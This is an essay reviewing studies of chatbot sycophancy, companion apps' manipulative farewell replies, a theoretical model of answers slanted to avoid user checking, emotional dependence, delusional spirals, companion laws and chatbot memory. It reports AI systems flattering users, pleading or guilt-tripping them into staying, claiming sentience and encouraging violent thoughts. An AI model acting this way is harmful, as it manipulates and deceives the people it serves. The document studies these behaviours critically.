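Invented numbers can show how this could work. Suppose an impartial adviser would give five arguments for taking the client to court and five against. ChatGPT detects that the bookkeeper wants to sue, so it gives her six arguments for suing and four against. Her boss, who would rather settle, gets six arguments for settling and four against. If both know that ChatGPT shifts one argument toward the user's side, they read the advice as five to five and become less sure of their first idea. Now suppose a new version gives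 each of them eight arguments for their own side and two against. If they still correct by one, each reads the advice as seven to three for their own side, and it does much less to bring them together.

On this account, flattery does little harm unless it exceeds what people have come to expect. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits the idea that experience teaches them how much to correct for flattery. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made this correction.

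Other explanations had less support. People who chatted longer didn't converge more, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. Praise also didn't seem to help people accept criticism.

### Quarrels, politics and three weeks of advice

Experiments on more personal subjects are less reassuring. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

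They then asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version affirmed what the person had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in such a conflict and read a single reply, found larger effects. In one of these, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

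*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 3,285 people's opinions about gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. According to Iyer, a short conversation with a chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain of them. A chatbot told to disagree made views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o with neither instruction didn't make views significantly more extreme.

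Only one of these projects followed people over several weeks, and it concerns their relationships. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies. The two findings in its title come from different studies. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem once, with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

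In the longer study, 1,364 people either used no AI or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no better or worse than the neutral group's. The difference in satisfaction is small, and because the comparison is with the neutral chatbot, it doesn't show that users of the sycophantic one were less satisfied than people who used no AI.

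### How the results can all hold

The four projects asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Subject | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly economic decisions | No chatbot | About 3 minutes per decision | Opposite-leaning people 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Cheng and colleagues | Real personal conflicts | A chatbot that disapproved | Eight turns | 25% more convinced of being in the right |
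| Rathje and colleagues | Political opinions | Neutral control or a chatbot that disagreed | One short conversation | Views 2.68 points more extreme |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | A neutral chatbot | 12 conversations in three weeks | Social satisfaction 0.19 points lower |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Cheng and colleagues measured the difference between the effects of an approving chatbot and a disapproving one. They did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as quiet agreement. Some of the difference may arise because the disapproving chatbot made people more contrite than they would have been on their own.

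In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one after a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that ordinary agreement may do less damage than the 25% figure implies. However, Cheng and colleagues' affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial products do, so its behaviour wasn't exaggerated.

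The studies agree where they can be compared. More sycophancy left people closer to their starting point in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and in the experiments on conflicts and politics. Neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot without special instructions made people more extreme on average.

The type of decision probably matters too. A chatbot may be able to supply a fact that someone working out a tax bill has missed, but in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no difference between moral tasks and the rest, but their moral tasks were about things like sharing money with strangers or pricing a carbon offset, and nobody had to defend something they had done. They accept that sycophancy may do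 more harm where people's identity is at stake.

Longer exposure might weaken or strengthen these effects. If people learn to correct for one-sided arguments, the effect on their decisions should weaken with experience. But the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. The bookkeeper could know that her companion always takes her side, allow for that when she decides whether to sue, and still find her sister less understanding by comparison.

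There is also evidence that the parts of sycophancy that please people differ from the parts that persuade them. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation made conversations more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments was the best predictor of how far people's choices converged, followed by agreement and then flattery. A company's assistant could therefore keep a warm tone and still give both sides of a question. Whether it would do so depends on its training, since a reward model may learn to reward slanted facts as well as the kind words that accompanied them.

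### Whether users want more of it

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users didn't prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on this choice for 1% of participants, so it had some consequence. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. These differences are tiny, and the last is barely distinguishable from chance, but they are still evidence that users don't strongly want extra flattery.

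To see what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

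Other studies, however, found that people prefer sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more willing to return to the affirming chatbot than to the disapproving one, and they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people each had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

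These findings are compatible if people like a chatbot more as it becomes more agreeable, up to some point, and then like it less. The studies that found a preference for sycophancy compared an agreeable chatbot with neutral or critical ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreeableness users like best.

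If so, competition would push companies towards that level and keep them there, and an outside observer would see no trend. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces aren't making sycophancy worse, while Cheng and colleagues conclude that these forces are unlikely to reduce it. Both conclusions can be right, and the disagreement is over whether the present level does harm. The evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't harm practical decisions. There is more reason to worry about quarrels and close relationships, though the effects measured against a neutral chatbot are small.

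The preferred level may also vary with the user and the subject. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating and wanted the chatbot to just answer the question. Others, including people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, actively sought affirming replies. The 102-model comparison used practical tasks and only each model's first reply, so it provides little evidence about companions or about what happens after weeks of conversation.

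People also object to some forms of sycophancy more than others. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: excitement about the conversation, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and uncritical agreement. People thought better of chatbots that seemed excited and worse of obsequious ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. These readers were judging how a chatbot treated somebody else, and people may be more tolerant of flattery aimed at themselves.

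If users object only to fawning, competition would lead companies to remove the fawning but keep the agreement. Sycophancy would then be harder to notice, and the advice would be no more balanced. This might also explain why users' survey answers can differ from their actual use. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, for example, had done better than its alternatives on daily return visits before people began mocking its tone.

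### Agreement as a way to escape checking

Companies have a reason to supply agreement because users like it. Cheng and Reshidi's *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows that a company could gain from sycophancy even if users didn't value agreement. In the paper's model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, for example at mathematics. It wants users to believe the chatbot is just as reliable on their own questions, because otherwise they may leave for a rival. Users can't observe this reliability directly, so they have to judge it from the answers.

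A well-informed source relies more on its evidence and less on what people already think, so its answers tend to be bolder. A weak chatbot that imitates a well-informed one will therefore exaggerate, even though agreeing with the user might seem a better way to look good.

Suppose the bookkeeper expects a court claim to take 10 weeks, and the chatbot's best estimate, after weighing its evidence against her expectation, is 12. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the chatbot gives its evidence a weight of 30%, while a chatbot as reliable as advertised would give its evidence 97%. If the bookkeeper never checks answers, the company does best when the chatbot exaggerates every difference from her expectation by 80%, so it answers 13.6 weeks instead of 12. The best answer for the company falls to 12.4 weeks if she checks a quarter of all answers at random, and is still 12.1 even if she checks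 every one.

The direction can reverse if she checks surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. When the advertised reliability is close to perfect, the company's problem comes down to making this product as small as possible:

α(*y*) × (*v* + (*y* − *t*)²)

Here *y* is how far the answer is from what the user expects, and *t* is how far the chatbot's own estimate is from that expectation. The chance that the user checks the answer is α(*y*), and *v* is the chatbot's remaining uncertainty, measured as the average squared error of its estimate. The term in brackets measures how badly a check would reflect on the chatbot.

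In the example *t* is 2 weeks. Suppose that the estimate is typically off by 2 weeks, so *v* is 4. Suppose also that the bookkeeper checks 20% of answers that match her expectation, and that each week of surprise adds 10 percentage points. Then:

| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared error a check reveals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks (what she expects) | 20% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 11 weeks | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
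| 12 weeks (the chatbot's own estimate) | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 13 weeks | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |

The value is lowest at about 11.3 weeks. The company accepts a slightly worse answer in exchange for less scrutiny, and the bookkeeper hears something closer to what she already believed.

Both motives operate when the advertised reliability is high but not perfect. In the paper's main illustration, the chance that a user checks an answer rises from zero towards a quarter as the answer becomes more surprising. The best policy slants about 85% of answers towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest. Cheng and Reshidi prove that completely honest reporting is never the best policy, however users check. They also find that sycophancy disappears when the chatbot is nearly as reliable as advertised, because checking would then reveal little.

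If this mechanism operates, a company couldn't remove all sycophancy by ignoring thumbs-up ratings. But the model is purely theoretical and includes only one company. Rivals appear only as the reason the company wants to look reliable. The model also assumes that the company sets its policy in advance and that users know the policy. No evidence shows that any company has reasoned this way.

Training on user signals could lead to the same result even if no one planned it. Suppose people press thumbs down when they catch a mistake, but look for mistakes only in answers that surprise them. Errors that match what users already believe would then get no thumbs down, and the chatbot would learn to make more of them.

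### What a second, plainer assistant does

If ChatGPT tells the bookkeeper that her harsh letter is justified and Gemini tells her that the client has a point, she may change her mind about the client. She may also conclude that ChatGPT tends to take her side, and trust its praise less. Or she may decide that Gemini doesn't understand the situation and stop asking it about such things.

Some people use a second assistant to detect flattery. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who had noticed that Claude or Gemini criticized the same material that ChatGPT praised. Comparing responses could help people correct for flattery more accurately by showing them how large it is. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so their posts can't show how often a second assistant reveals it to someone who hasn't.

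Other evidence suggests that users could side with the sycophantic assistant over the plainer one. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described sycophantic models as objective or fair. These findings also cast some doubt on the theory that people knowingly correct for flattery, though someone might discount a chatbot's praise without thinking the chatbot is biased. In the study where people tried three styles side by side, more than half still chose the sycophantic one.

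If people do correct for flattery, this could cause trouble when they use two products. Someone accustomed to a chatbot that gives eight arguments for her side and two against might learn to move three to the other side. If she applies the same correction to an assistant that gives five and five, she will read its answer as two for and eight against, and the balanced assistant will seem hostile. A company that reduced its chatbot's flattery while its rivals did not could face this problem with every user who came from a rival, so it would have a reason to keep flattering even if users saw through it.

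A second assistant makes answers easier to check, but in Cheng and Reshidi's model the effect depends on which answers people check. Suppose the bookkeeper now pastes surprising answers into Gemini, so that each week of difference between the answer and her expectation adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a check instead of 10. The product in the table stays at 1.6 for an answer of 10 weeks but rises to 2.0 for 11 weeks and 2.4 for 12. The company now does best if its chatbot repeats her expectation. If she instead checked the same share of all answers, regardless of surprise, the company's best answer in this limiting case would be the chatbot's honest estimate of 12 weeks. Both results assume that Gemini reliably gives the true answer, which it doesn't, especially if she tells it what she hopes to hear.

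Like some participants in Pyo and colleagues' study, she could also divide her use, relying on Gemini for interest calculations and taking her quarrels to ChatGPT or her companion. The plainer assistant would keep her as a user but have no influence on her in the subjects where flattery seems to do the most harm.

None of these experiments measured what happens to people's judgement when they take the same problem to a flattering chatbot and a plain one. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but they recorded which of the three chatbots people chose and why, not whether people saw their problem differently afterwards. A four-group experiment, like the one needed to measure two chatbots' joint effect, could test this with one flattering chatbot and one plain one, varying which people consulted first. It would have to record both what people decided and which assistant they opened the following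 week. If it recorded only their decisions, a plain assistant that corrected people once and then lost them as users would look like a success.

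## Emotional attachment and the moment of leaving

If Gemini wrote better letters than ChatGPT, the bookkeeper could switch and lose very little. Her Replika companion is harder to replace, because a new one wouldn't be the one she told about the client. Companion companies sell this bond, and they build it partly through the persona. Each Replika user designs a single character, which appears as an animated figure in a room the user can decorate. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps and found that characters professed a connection with the user very soon after the first messages, and that many expressed vulnerability or longing.

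Such talk invites the user to confide in return. Research that Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* suggests people grow close to a chatbot mainly because they feel it understands and validates them. The companion also answers at any hour, which few friends do.

Many people form these bonds without looking for them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of this was role-play, in which affection is part of the story.

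Chatbot use can also turn into companionship over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the first, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done both before.

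Users' attachment to a companion gives a company an advantage that a good feed doesn't. A rival with similar videos and a better ranking can take a feed's users, but a rival's companion may be wittier or kinder and still feel like a stranger to the user, even if the stored conversations could be moved over. A company with attached users can therefore fall behind on quality for a while without losing them. Rauh and colleagues found that the text and images in the five apps they studied were far from the best available. That fits this idea, though the companies may simply be saving money on computing.

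Still, most users are able to leave. Companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, and in the one-year study 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had mainly wanted companionship were about as likely to have stopped as everyone else. Emotional attachment may make leaving hard for a minority of users but only slightly harder for the average user.

For that minority, leaving can be hard because the relationship has no natural end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about deleting an account or leaving it idle. One worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. The paper largely speculates about causes, and lists engagement optimization as one possible reason companions lack an ending.

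### What six apps did when a user said goodbye

Unlike people watching a video feed, chatbot users sometimes say goodbye before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Among the longest conversations, the share rose above half. Because a goodbye shows when a user is about to leave, the app can reply at that moment.

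De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular companion apps to see what the apps do with that chance. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although only the replies came from real products. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics.

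Excluding Flourish, 37.4% of the replies (374 of 1,000) used at least one tactic. Across all six apps, the share is 31%. Some press accounts give 43%, which may come from an earlier version of the paper. It is also the average without Flourish and Chai, which had the lowest rate of the other five apps.

The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of Flourish's 200 replies used a tactic. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras, so its result fits the idea that income drives the behaviour. But Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's or Talkie's, even though all three carried advertising.

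The audit also cannot show that any company planned these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clingy goodbye without being designed to. If people then wrote back, training on user signals could make such goodbyes more common.

### What people did next

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of the five tactics. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines these results with those from the apps.

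| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
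| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

All five tactics kept people longer. Hinting at something left unsaid had the largest effect, raising the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The paper's claim that engagement rose "by up to 14×" comes from this result. Time rose less, from 16 seconds to 98. Message counts favor this tactic because people have to write back to learn what the companion left unsaid.

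A second experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. Anger explained part of the extra writing that followed the harsher tactics. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% did so politely or otherwise softened their answer, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

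Of the tactics that extend use, only restraint, neglect and pressure also raised the intention to quit, by between 15 and 28 points, although the abstract attributes this effect to the tactics in general. The complaint about leaving too soon and the hint of something unsaid made no detectable difference, and the hint kept people longest. Readers recognized the hint as manipulative but didn't hold it against the app.

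### When a rival is one tap away

For a rough estimate of what these results could mean for a company, suppose users visit for 15 minutes a day and always say goodbye. Suppose 10% of them quit each month, so the average user stays for ten months. The hint adds 82 seconds to each visit, or about 9%, so total use rises as long as the hint doesn't push the monthly loss of users above 10.9%. Grabbing the user's arm adds 47 seconds, or about 5%, so the limit is about 10.5%.

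In the experiment, restraint raised the intention to quit from 46 to 74, an increase of about 60%, while the hint did not raise it. Even if restraint increased actual departures by only a tenth as much, the company would lose more use than it gained.

An irritated user can leave a companion more easily if she has a good alternative. If the bookkeeper's companion grabbed her arm and she had Nomi on the same phone, she could spend the evening with Nomi instead. Competition should therefore discourage companions from grabbing a user's arm, but not from using tactics that users don't mind, such as ChatGPT's milder flattery. It may even encourage the hint, because the extra minute a user stays can come out of time she would have spent with a rival.

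The apps hadn't reached that point when De Freitas and colleagues examined them. Neglect and restraint together appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies, despite their apparent drawbacks. Companies may not have tested farewells separately, or they may have judged them by short experiments. Extra messages show up the same evening, but a user who tires of a needy companion may take months to leave. Regular users may also react differently from people who read one line from an app they don't know. Someone in a romantic role-play could take the companion grabbing their arm as part of the story. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find a plea not to leave harder to ignore.

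### Levels, diaries and daily rewards

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues looked beyond farewells to the rest of the apps' design. They followed a script through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from creating an account to cancelling a subscription. Two researchers then reviewed each recording for dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

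They marked 276 instances across the five apps. More than a third involved how the apps presented choices, such as a large button to subscribe and a tiny cross to decline. In Paradot, a user who clicked to see the "memories" her character was forming got an offer to upgrade first. The counts depend on judgement, since people can disagree about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The counts also come from one new account per app, so they can't show what happens after a year.

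The features that use the relationship matter more for competition than the buttons do. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level, which rises as the user does certain things and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". They also give a daily reward in virtual money, which is worth nothing elsewhere. Replika's character keeps a diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away, and some entries seem to encourage the user to reveal more about herself. A user with a high level and saved virtual money has a reason to stay even if she has grown tired of the conversation.

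The researchers also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character pleaded with them and wrote that it would miss them deeply. The characters on Linky and Replika asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's character described itself walking away, and Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression. These were single replies, but they extend the farewell study's findings from closing a chat to ending the relationship.

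### Loneliness in the short and the long run

Conversations with AI companions seem to help people in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. People underestimated this benefit in advance, and it continued over a week of daily use.

Longer trials have had more mixed results. In a month-long trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day, by text or with one of two voices, and told some of them what kind of subject to discuss. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

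A smaller trial gives some reason to doubt that companions are habit-forming for everyone. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

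The first Character.AI study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covered people who had chosen to use a chatbot. Users who said they mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on a standardized scale of well-being. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Overall, however, intensive use was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to want companionship from the chatbot, which suggests that some of them were already unhappy when they started using it.

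The one-year study surveyed people twice to try to separate cause from effect. Chatbot use in the first survey didn't directly predict well-being in the second. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did reported less time with others in person and lower well-being a year later. Chatbot use was only very weakly linked to lower well-being through less time with people. Each standard deviation of use was associated with a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route.

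Even this may not be an effect of the chatbot. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so someone who had lost touch with friends for other reasons might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. They also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly because those people had left the recruitment website.

Loneliness could also be both a cause and an effect of companion use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which people turned to companions because they were lonely and became more cut off from others as they continued. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research suggesting the same pattern. Companions could still bring relief in the short run. If the bookkeeper's companion comforts her on Tuesday night, she may not call her sister, and after a year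 of this her sister may have stopped expecting a call.

That would benefit the company commercially even if nobody there wanted it. A user with fewer people to talk to gets more out of the companion and comes back more often. She could switch to a rival companion, but the company behind it would have the same commercial interest in her spending her evenings with its product.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

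Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In psychology, attachment usually means a tie to someone a person seeks out under stress and misses when they are apart. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but concluded that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead described involvement as a wide spectrum.

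Other researchers have found people whose accounts match the usual criteria for addiction. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, many users thought about the chatbot at the expense of everything else. Some had tried and failed to stop, or became distressed without access. The most common type was immersion in role-play, which some people preferred to their actual lives.

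Both findings can be right, because some people can have these symptoms even if the evidence is too weak to define a new disorder or show how common it is. Rauh and colleagues cite experimental evidence on one part of attachment, a study by Kirk and others in which people felt more distress at separation from chatbots designed to seek a relationship.

Competing companies can profit from users who return more often than they would like, whether or not a psychiatrist would call them addicted. If most users are only mildly involved, as the review suggests, a company's averages will mostly reflect people who are fine, and the few who aren't may send a large share of the messages.

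### Conversations that lead into delusion

For a few users, the relationship with a chatbot has become part of a serious mental health crisis. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat records from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, many of whom they reached through a support group. The 391,562 messages were too many to read, so the researchers had a language model label them and checked a sample by hand.

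More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When a user expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message that declared romantic interest or friendship. Such messages also tended to occur close to claims that the chatbot was sentient. The declarations may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to make them. Either way, a company that measured success only by the number of messages would have counted these conversations among its best.

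The study can't show how common such spirals are or what started them. The researchers selected cases of harm and left out records without signs of delusion. They had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so they can't rule out that a high rate of sycophancy is normal for long chats with the same models. The study also provides no direct evidence about competition.

### When the company changes the companion

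A company can also end a relationship that its users want to keep. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users reported something like grief. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a newer study that found the same response to updates of a companion's personality. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed five Reddit forums, found that users separate the companion from the software it runs on. How they react depends partly on whom they blame for the change and whether they think it is permanent. No major platform had designed an ending for such relationships.

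The largest case involved an assistant, GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led the company to bring it back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

That share understates the attachment, because people had to pay and then select the older model from a menu. With more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people, though that is still a tiny part of the business.

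These events are some evidence that a company can lose users by making its model safer. OpenAI reversed a product decision within days, so it very likely thought the complaints mattered. Turley's complaint two months later that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people is further evidence. But people who protested didn't necessarily cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI hasn't published how many users left over the change. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides safety, so some complaints were about style or about losing a familiar tool.

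Attachment to GPT-4o may even have kept some people from leaving ChatGPT. No rival could offer the model, so for six months a ChatGPT subscription was the obvious way to keep it. But a competitor could offer a similar manner to anyone who found GPT-5 cold. A company that reduces users' dependence while its rivals don't therefore risks losing the users who most need the change, because they are also the most likely to object to it.

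### What companion laws require

A law can remove that disadvantage by binding every company at once, but the first companion laws deal mainly with disclosure and emergencies. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for crises, and reminders to all users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human.

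Neither law, as passed, restricts what a companion may say to someone who wants to leave, or stops a company from training on engagement. An early version of the California bill would have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Telling users that a companion is an AI probably does little to counter the farewell tactics. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and many still excused themselves politely. A reminder every three hours would also come too late, since the most effective tactic works in under two minutes.

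European law may reach further. Rauh and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and they ask whether the ban could cover dark patterns in companion apps. They also want regulators to classify systems that readily form relationships as high-risk, and to use existing consumer law against misleading subscription offers. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require companies offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit, and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave.

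Lawsuits affect the incentive in another way, because a company pays according to the harm it is found to have caused. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI that included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. Character.AI, which was also sued, has ended open-ended role-play for users under 18. But a lawsuit requires a serious injury that someone can trace to a product, and the ordinary case is an adult who stays 82 seconds longer than she meant to. A rule against holding people back after they say goodbye would cover her too. It would also bind rivals, so a company that obeyed it wouldn't lose those seconds to a competitor still free to use the tactic.

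## Memory, switching and what passes from one assistant to another

Even a user who feels no attachment to her chatbot can lose something by leaving it. The bookkeeper's ChatGPT account holds notes on her firm, her clients and how she likes letters written, which a new assistant would lack. Companies now offer tools for moving such notes, so what one company's assistant recorded about a user can enter another company's product. This is one of several ways rival models can affect each other.

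### What a chatbot stores about a user

When a chatbot seems to remember someone, software around the model has stored text about her and added it to her new message. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, list the kinds of store involved, such as conversation logs, user profiles and searchable databases. Companies use them in roughly three ways:

- **Saved facts.** The software keeps short notes, such as "User works for a building firm", and adds them to later conversations.
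- **Retrieval.** The software searches past chats for passages close in meaning to the new message and adds the best matches.
- **Summaries.** A model condenses many chats into a short profile and updates it from time to time.

Users can also supply context themselves. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compares standing instructions, project folders with their own files, and connections to email or calendars. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters of standing instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid ones. Claude's memory is on by default even for free users, but only paying users can search their old chats.

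The best evidence on what a chatbot saves comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Das and colleagues (2026). They asked 80 regular ChatGPT users to request their data from OpenAI and donate it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. For 96% of these memories, the user's message contained no phrase such as "remember" or "note that", so ChatGPT had apparently saved them without being asked. The true share may be a little lower, because people can ask in other words. About 7% of the memories contained especially sensitive data, mostly on health, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such data unasked.

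Just over half of the memories described the user's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a desire, meaning a preference, wish or goal. Many of ChatGPT's memories are therefore about what people want, which is what a preference shift would change.

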